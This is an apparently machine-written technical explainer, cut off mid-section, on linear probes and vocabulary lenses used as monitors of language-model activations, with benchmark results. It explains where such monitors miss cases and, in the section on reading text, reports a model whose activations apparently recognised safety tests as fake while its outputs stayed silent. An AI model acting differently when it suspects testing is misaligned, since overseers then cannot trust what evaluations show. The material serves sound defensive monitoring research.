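# Linear Concept Probes as Cheap Monitors of Language Model Activations

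## Activations, directions and probes

A linear concept probe is a small classifier that tests for one concept, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack, in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. It multiplies those numbers by a fixed list of weights, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The probe serves as a monitor when a developer runs it on a model in use and acts on the result. It adds little computation because the model already computes the numbers, but it works only if the concept corresponds to a fixed pattern in them.

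### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. The models discussed here are transformers, networks that pass the sequence through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). At each token position the model keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have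 tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

An activation mostly represents the token at its position in the early layers, and a prediction of the next token after the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the model gets this prediction by multiplying the final activation vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

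Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, show that adding a single vector to the stream can carry something like "capital of" from one context to another. They asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland and applied the unembedding matrix at intermediate layers. At layer 18 the top-scoring token was "Poland". The feed-forward part of layer 19 then added its output vector, and the top token became "Warsaw". When they added that vector in an unrelated run, on a nonsense sequence containing "China", the top token became "Beijing". The effect was weaker across all the world capitals they tried, with the right city typically rising from about tenth place to third and coming first in 21.3% of cases.

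Rotating the whole residual stream space and adjusting the model's matrices to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so no single entry of the residual stream has a special status. It therefore makes sense to look for concepts along directions at any angle to the coordinate axes.

### Dot products and cosines

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A concept vector is a direction meant to track some concept. For example, the dot product of the concept vector v = (1, 2, 2) and the activation a = (2, 1, 2) is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. A vector perpendicular to v, such as (2, −1, 0), has a dot product of 0 with v, and a vector at more than 90° to v has a negative one.

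The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends on both size and direction. Both v and a have length 3 (the square root of 1 + 4 + 4), and their dot product is 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. The vector b = (8, 4, −1) has length 9. Its dot product with v is higher, at 14, but its cosine with v is only 14/27, or 0.52. The dot product is higher for b because b is longer, even though a points more nearly the same way as v.

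Dividing the dot product by the activation's length can change the ranking of scores, but dividing by the concept vector's length alone cannot, because it changes every score by the same factor. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, score their concept vectors by cosine, whereas the basic linear probe in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, averages raw dot products over the tokens of a prompt. A probe usually also adds a constant, and often passes the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Most methods for finding a concept vector start from labelled examples.

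### The linear representation hypothesis

A dot product can be taken with any vector, but this does not guarantee that a given concept has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that many concepts do. Its best-known early evidence concerns word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language models assigned to whole words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant offset, so the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to "queen". This kind of arithmetic correctly answered almost 40% of their syntactic analogy questions. Such results depend a good deal on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one later set of word vectors reportedly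 scored 75% on analogies of this form and below 30% on a larger benchmark.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the hypothesis popular in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their version, we can describe a network's activations using separately understandable features (roughly, concepts), each with a direction. An activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They expect this because networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the idea using pairs of words that differ in one concept. In their account, a concept's direction can be used both to measure the concept with a linear probe and to change it by adding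 a vector. However, their theory covers only the last layer before the unembedding matrix, as Lee and colleagues point out, and monitors commonly read a layer near the middle.

The hypothesis is false if it means that models represent every concept by a direction. Several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weaker claim, that some concepts have directions, is well supported, for example for sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Lee and colleagues object that this weaker claim is hard to refute, and that a direction for one concept in one model is no evidence of a direction for another concept, or for the same concept in a later model.

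A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linearity. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" on the same model reached 99%. Someone building a monitor for "deception" or "cyber misuse" therefore cannot assume that the model has a direction for the category they labelled, and has to test each combination of concept, model and layer.

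### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably handles far more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent the extra concepts along overlapping directions. This could work because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many *almost* perpendicular directions, and because most concepts are absent from most texts, so concepts with overlapping directions are seldom present together. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) gives an early version of the idea, describing the several senses of an ambiguous word as lying in linear superposition within its one vector. Elhage and colleagues later demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries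 over to real networks.

The cost of overlap is interference, and it falls directly on dot-product scores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write out what a score contains. Let an activation h be the sum of concept directions w₁, w₂ and so on, present at strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, plus a remainder r. The score for concept 1, read with a vector v, is then

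v·h = (v·w₁)f₁ + (v·w₂)f₂ + (v·w₃)f₃ + … + v·r

The first term is the signal. The middle terms are cross-talk from other concepts, and the last term comes from whatever the sum of directions doesn't capture.

Toy Models of Superposition (Elhage et al.) describes a small network that represents five features in two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. If a probe uses a concept's own direction, a neighbouring concept at strength 3 can cause a false alarm, because it scores 0.93 when the probe's concept is absent, and the probe's concept itself scores 1 at strength 1. Directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81, so when two such concepts are both present at strength 1, a probe for either one scores only 0.19 and a monitor may miss it. Real models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps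 between directions, but they also have many more concepts whose overlaps can add up.

A better choice of v can remove some of this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction along which a model represents a concept from the vector that best reads it. The vector that reads "cat" need not match the "cat" direction, but it must be at least nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, such as "happy". The paper also shows that reading concepts linearly requires more width than storing them. Suppose a model has m concepts, of which at most k are present at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a width proportional to k log(m/k) suffices. If a dot product must recover every concept to within a fixed error, the width has to grow nearly as k², so doubling k roughly quadruples the required width instead of roughly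 doubling it. This second bound applies to reading all m concepts at once. A monitor reads only a few, so it can work with less width, provided its vectors are nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts that appear in its traffic.

This also means that a concept may be present even if a linear probe for it performs poorly. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but no linear decoder explains more than half of the variance of either.

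### From diagnostic to monitor

Probes were first used to study networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image, but they can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is, and does not prove that the network uses it. The paper's results on a simple digit-recognition task are another reason for caution, because passing the images through random, untrained layers was enough to cut the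 probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Using a probe as a monitor takes little new mathematics. The model's weights stay fixed, but the probe now runs on live requests, and a score above the threshold triggers an action. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has since put probes for cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of Gemini. The engineering is harder, because software that serves large models processes tokens from many users' requests in one pass, and each activation has to be matched to the right request. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool that does this and separates probes that can halt an answer from probes that only observe.

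### Why not read the text?

A developer could instead have a second language model read all of the first model's inputs and outputs, a setup that *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls a text monitor. Kramár and colleagues note that this may double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model has just computed. It can also score every token during the same pass, so it can flag an answer while the model is still writing it.

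The text may also omit something that affects what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments with the J-lens, a method that translates an activation into vocabulary words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count, but its activations also yielded "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, activations sometimes yielded "fake" or "fictional", apparently because the model recognised the situation as a test, even when its outputs included no such statement. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

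Hazenoot and colleagues had four models judge whether sentences from financial texts concerned environmental, social or governance matters, and compared the models' yes-or-no answers with linear probes on the same models' activations. The probes were more accurate in all twelve comparisons. On governance they were right about 86% of the time, against 76% to 84% for the answers. However, the probes were trained on labelled sentences, while the models answered without that training. A classifier based on word frequencies and trained on the same labels also reached 86%, so much of the governance gap may reflect the training labels. The results on environmental sentences are stronger evidence for the value of the activations, since the probes reached 94% to 95%, compared with 93% for the best model's answers and 88% for the word-frequency classifier.

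### Error rates and AUROC

At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of real cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The false negative rate, the share of real cases that it misses, is one minus the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold makes the probe flag more real cases and more harmless ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If two harmful prompts score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so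 the AUROC is 0.75.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be weak in practice, because AUROC includes performance at thresholds that would be unacceptable in use. The best probe design of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. When harmful requests are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with the probe's rates would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 43 true ones.

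## Computing a concept vector from labelled examples

A developer usually builds a concept vector by collecting two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, running both through the model and looking for a direction that separates their activations. The resulting probe is small: for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, it consists of 4,096 weights and a threshold. The calculation is fairly simple, and much of the probe's quality depends on the choice of texts, token position and layer.

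### Choosing the examples

The two sets should differ in the concept and in little else, because the vector will track whatever separates them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple true and false statements with fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." But true statements about cities are also more predictable text. Across the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned, so a vector fitted to them might track predictability instead. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because "France" is still the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". If the training data includes both versions, high predictability no longer consistently indicates a true statement.

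For more abstract concepts, researchers can use the prompt to ask the model about the concept directly. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template that instructs the model to consider how much of a concept the text contains and ends with "The amount of [concept] is". They read the activation at the end, where the model is about to give its estimate. For a behaviour such as honesty, they compare a prompt that calls for the behaviour with a reference prompt that doesn't. A monitor that relies on such a template must also add it to live requests, which gives the model extra tokens to process.

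A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a probe. In Hazenoot and colleagues' study of financial sentences, a probe trained on 100 labelled sentences reached the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers in eight of twelve combinations of model and topic. With 250 sentences, it did so in eleven.

### Choosing the token position

A text of 50 tokens gives 50 activations per layer, and the developer has to reduce them to one vector per example. Common choices are the last token's activation, the average over tokens, and the maximum of each entry over tokens.

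To choose a token position, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in single activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The model's answer changed when they copied an activation at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They took their truth vectors from the full stop, at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

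No token position is best for every concept. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results from the last token on environmental sentences, and from the maximum over tokens on social and governance sentences. A monitor of long conversations also needs a separate rule for combining the scores of many tokens.

### Difference of means and the linear discriminant

Let μ₁ be the average activation on examples with the concept and μ₀ the average on examples without it. The simplest concept vector is the difference of means:

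v = μ₁ − μ₀

This ignores how activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis takes that into account by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose activations have only two entries, x₁ and x₂. They average (0, 0) on examples without the concept and (1, 0) on examples with it, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

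The difference of means gives a score equal to x₁. The two classes' average scores differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the classes are 1.0 standard deviation apart. For bell-shaped scores, a separation of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here the AUROC is about 0.76.

The discriminant vector is (1, −0.8)/(1 − 0.8²), or (2.78, −2.22). It gives average scores 2.78 apart with a standard deviation of 1.67, so the separation is 1.67 and the AUROC is about 0.88. The large negative weight on x₂ helps, even though x₂ has the same average in both classes, because x₂ predicts the noise in x₁. When x₂ is higher by 1, x₁ tends to be higher by 0.8, with or without the concept. Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ removes this shared variation and cuts the standard deviation to 0.6, while the averages stay 1 apart.

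With a threshold halfway between the class averages, a harmless text at (1.5, 1.9) scores 1.5 on the difference of means. That is well above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises a false alarm. On the same scale, the text scores 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.9 = −0.02 on the discriminant, which raises no alarm.

The improvement depends on the correlation between x₁ and x₂. If they were uncorrelated in new text, the discriminant's AUROC would drop to 0.71, while the difference of means would still score 0.76. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

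Estimating Σ is also hard. For activations with 4,096 entries it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and with only 1,000 examples the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) handles this by shrinkage, replacing the estimate S with

βS + (1 − β)diag(S)

where β is between 0 and 1, and diag(S) keeps the variances but sets all the covariances to zero. A smaller β gives a more stable vector that corrects less for correlations.

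### Logistic and ridge regression

Logistic regression chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimise a loss on the training examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, uses the standard form:

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

Here xᵢ is the activation for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if not. An example adds little to the loss if its score is far on the correct side of zero, so examples near the boundary or on the wrong side affect w the most. A difference of means instead weights every example in a class equally.

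When there are more dimensions than examples, some direction almost always separates the training sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Making w longer then keeps reducing the loss, so developers usually add a penalty on the length of w. Marks and Tegmark also point out that if a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to that of truth, logistic regression tilts w to reduce interference from that feature. As with the discriminant, this can improve classification while moving w away from the direction along which the model represents truth. In their tests, the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression, including on datasets not used for training.

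Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares, with a penalty on the squared length of the probe vector w. With no penalty and enough data, w is parallel to the discriminant vector. As the penalty grows, w turns towards the difference of means, and the probe corrects less for correlations.

### Principal components

Zou and colleagues' method starts from pairs of texts and needs no labels to find the direction. For each pair it subtracts one activation from the other, giving a difference dᵢ. The concept vector is the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector v that maximises

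Σᵢ (v·dᵢ)²

Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the average of the differences. If every difference were the activation with the concept minus the activation without it, this step would remove the concept's shift. Randomly reversing the order within pairs avoids this.

The method fails when something other than the concept varies more within pairs than the concept does. In the two-dimensional example, pairing examples from the two classes at random gives the vector (0.81, 0.59) and an AUROC of only 0.67, because the examples vary most along the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ increase together. Closely matched pairs would cancel much of this variation.

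### Recursive Feature Machines

A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) finds a direction by way of a nonlinear predictor. It first fits a function f that predicts an example's label from its similarity to the training examples. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the direction in which a small change to the activation x would raise the prediction fastest. The method then computes the average gradient outer product:

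G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The method uses G to stretch the activations along the directions that affect the prediction most, then refits f, and repeats both steps several times. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final G, which is the direction along which the gradients are largest overall.

If f were linear, with f(x) = w·x + b, its gradient would be w everywhere and the top eigenvector would be w scaled to length 1. An RFM can therefore improve on linear regression only when the label depends nonlinearly on the activations or depends on several directions at once. When several directions matter, further eigenvectors can serve as additional concept vectors.

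### Length and sign

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because v and −v fit equally well. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) scale each vector to length 1 and choose the sign that makes its scores correlate positively with the labels. With these steps, the discriminant vector in the example becomes (0.78, −0.62).

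Activations also differ in length between layers. To put the layers on a similar scale, *Telling FIBS* divides each score by a fixed number for its layer, the root-mean-square length of that layer's activations on 512 training examples.

### Choosing the layer

Middle layers are a reasonable starting point. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks and found the best depth between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. When they probed the residual stream, moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, and lowered it in one model. The gain was 2.4 points when they probed the normalised copy of the stream that the layer's feed-forward part receives. A developer who tests only different depths may therefore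 miss a larger improvement from probing a different point within a layer.

The best depth also varies by concept. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts through 35 models, measuring at each layer how far apart the class averages are relative to the spread within the classes:

S = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀))

The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the entries. In GPT-2-XL, S was highest 27% of the way through the layers for negation and 94% for credibility. Many concepts had several peaks, and the average cosine between the vectors at a shallow and a deep peak ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. A vector computed at one layer may therefore work poorly at another.

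Henry acknowledges that S is only a rough guide to where a probe will work best. In the two-dimensional example, S is 0.71 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.8, but the AUROC of the best linear probe is 0.76 at a correlation of 0 and 0.88 at 0.8. Henry also reports that probing just past the low point of S that follows a peak was more precise than probing at the peak in 69% of 493 combinations of model and concept. This advantage largely disappeared when the comparison was with other layers at similar depth, so it seems to come from probing deeper.

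The choice of layer can even reverse a probe's labels. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became nearly perpendicular deeper in the model and aligned only in later layers. A probe trained on the plain statements at an early layer would tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

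The best layer can also depend on the test data. In *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026), the best layer was about the 15th from the end for the harder questions in a science benchmark and about the 13th from the end for the easier ones.

### Validating on held-out data

If a developer tries many layers and reports the best test result, that result will be somewhat too high. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect with twelve layers per model and found that it added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. The effect is small but could change the outcome of a close comparison.

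*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer using training data alone. It splits the training examples into five parts, keeping matched pairs together. For each of the model's 32 layers, it computes a difference of means on four parts and measures its AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. It then picks the layer with the highest average AUROC, or the earliest such layer if there is a tie. The difference of means suits this search because it needs no iterative fitting.

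The threshold should also be chosen on data separate from the test data. Hazenoot and colleagues chose the thresholds for their RFM vectors on a separate validation set. Choosing them on the test data would have raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average.

A developer can also combine layers instead of choosing one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a question. Across six models, a probe on the middle layer had an average AUROC of 0.900, and one on the last layer had 0.898. A probe on all layers together reached 0.936, but on Llama-3.3-70B it needed 81 times as many weights as a single-layer probe.

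### Detecting harmful, toxic and untruthful text

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer, then trained another predictor to combine the layers' scores into a final decision (*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, a preprint that later appeared in *Science*, 2026). They tested this on AgentHarm (harmful requests to AI agents), ToxicChat (toxic messages from real users) and TruthGen (truthful and untruthful answers), using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B.

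The performance measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). The table gives the average F1 over the three models, except for GPT-4o, which judged the texts directly.

| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component, best layer | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
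| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| RFM, best layer | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| RFM, all layers, combined by linear regression | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The model's own judgement | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Combining layers raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.07 on AgentHarm and by 0.03 to 0.07 on ToxicChat, but by less than 0.01 on TruthGen, where single layers already did well. RFM was clearly ahead only on AgentHarm. The principal-component method was inconsistent, scoring 0.67 on AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.03 with Gemma.

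The probes had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled examples. F1 also depends on the threshold, so a judge that rarely outputs "harmful" gets a low F1 even if it ranks the texts well. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a model trained for ToxicChat, scored 0.77 on that dataset, higher than any of the probes. According to UC San Diego, the researchers could not test their approach on closed commercial models such as Claude.

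### A test on financial text

Hazenoot and colleagues compared RFM vectors with ridge regression on sentences about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, a domain outside Beaglehole and colleagues' benchmarks. Both methods used the same 1,000 training and 500 test sentences per topic. Ridge regression was more accurate than the top RFM vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, although the researchers had expected RFM to do best. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve. Averaging the scores of the top five RFM vectors usually made the results worse.

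However, the two methods combined layers differently. For the ridge probes, a logistic regression learned a weight for each layer, while the RFM scores were plain averages of cosines over all layers. Beaglehole and colleagues learned such weights for RFM too in their combined detectors. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore come from how the scores were combined and not from the vectors.

RFM was also more sensitive to the prompt around each sentence. On governance, its accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points across seven wordings, compared with 3 to 5 for ridge probes on the last token. Prompts that defined the concept generally worked better than the bare sentence or a short question. The best ridge probes came within 0.6 points of language models fine-tuned for the environmental task, 1.2 points for the social task and 3.3 points for the governance task.

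Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether a higher score means more of the concept, using ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. The ridge score, computed from activations averaged over tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences, depending on the model and topic. The score from the average of five RFM vectors had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.83. This doesn't test whether a score can measure how strongly a single sentence expresses the concept.

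## Taking concept vectors from a full-vocabulary readout

A developer can also get concept vectors without labelled examples by using the model's own vocabulary. A full-vocabulary readout turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens describe the activation in words. Nearly every step is linear, so the score for one word is close to a dot product between the activation and a fixed vector. A monitor can compute just that dot product and skip the rest of the vocabulary.

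### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A model normalises its final residual-stream vector before applying the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token. The resulting scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation h from an earlier layer:

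softmax(U norm(h))

The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Merullo and colleagues used this readout on GPT2-Medium and saw the prediction change from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer, which is reasonable in late layers but not in earlier ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, using five kinds of prompt with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". It got none right in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before unembedding. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the corrected readout was right 91% of the time at layer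 5, while the logit lens reached 60% at layer 20. Some of that gap may come from the network itself learning that Thursday follows Wednesday.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a linear correction for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a vector b before unembedding:

softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

Training chooses A and b to minimise the difference between this output and the model's final prediction, measured as the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. *Tuned Lens*, the method's documentation, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. In Billa's tests, the tuned lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but this closed only part of the gap.

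### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring how changes to the activation affect the final layer.

Suppose we change the activation hₜ at one layer and position t by a small amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. For very small changes this effect is linear, and a Jacobian matrix describes it. The entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j of hₜ. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices over prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

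J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ]

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

Each layer has its own J, a square matrix with as many rows as the residual stream has entries. If J were the identity matrix, the readout would be the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word and how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens can also detect words that the model is not about to output next.

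Gurnee and colleagues compute J from 1,000 128-token sequences sampled from text similar to the model's pretraining data. They run the model on a sequence, store its activations, and set a gradient of 1 on entry i of the final vector at every position at once. They then backpropagate, the method used in training to compute how each number affects a result. One backward pass gives row i of the Jacobian for every layer. They repeat this for each entry, then average over positions and sequences. A backward pass sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. Because the sequences have equal length, the difference only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

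For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout. Other changes, such as holding the attention patterns fixed or counting only later positions, made little difference to what the lens recovered.

The J-lens can work with much less text. On Sonnet 4.5, it outperformed both older lenses with as few as 10 sequences, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection for open models, uses 25 prompts per lens. Early layers need more prompts than later ones. On GPT-2 Medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the error in J is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, and that the error is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 would therefore need about 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 for the same precision.

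### Which lens recovers intermediate concepts?

To complete "the animal that spins webs has" with the number of legs, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. *J-Space* (2026) applies two lenses to this prompt on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29.

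Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically on Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, misspelt words, rhyming couplets and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. The word counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. They plotted the share of words recovered against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

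The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the evocative passages, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and the evocative passages.

The lenses gave different readouts for a factual prompt that requires the model to name the colour of a planet, which means finding "Mars" before "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onwards, ahead of "Mars".

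The tuned lens skips ahead to the output because its training rewards using any clue that helps predict it, whether or not the model uses that clue. An early activation may show what kind of token the answer will be, and the lens can then do well by reporting the most likely token of that kind. In the rhymes and evocative passages, the next token at the tested position was only a line break or a full stop, which explains why the tuned lens did so badly there. In the first third of the layers, the lens's matrix A was close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage in predicting the output came from b, which is the same for every input. Skipping ahead is a serious drawback for a monitor, because a concept worth detecting, such as "fake", may never appear in the output.

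The J-lens has the opposite profile. It was the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence of whether a lens finds intermediate concepts. This limits what we can conclude from *Anthropic's J-Lens*, which found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction on GPT-2 Medium. Another critical post, *J-Lens*, describes a failed replication on GPT-2 in which the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. But an unsigned tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the six-set comparison on a small Qwen model and found the J-lens ahead on every set, with 0.78 against 0.43 on misspelt words. The J-lens may still work less well on small models than on the much larger ones used for its main results.

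In GPT-2 Medium, a few directions dominate J and give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. *Anthropic's J-Lens* suggests reducing their influence by replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the readout approaches the logit lens. At layer 12, a mixture of J and I had a next-token score of 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens alone.

### From a full readout to one dot product

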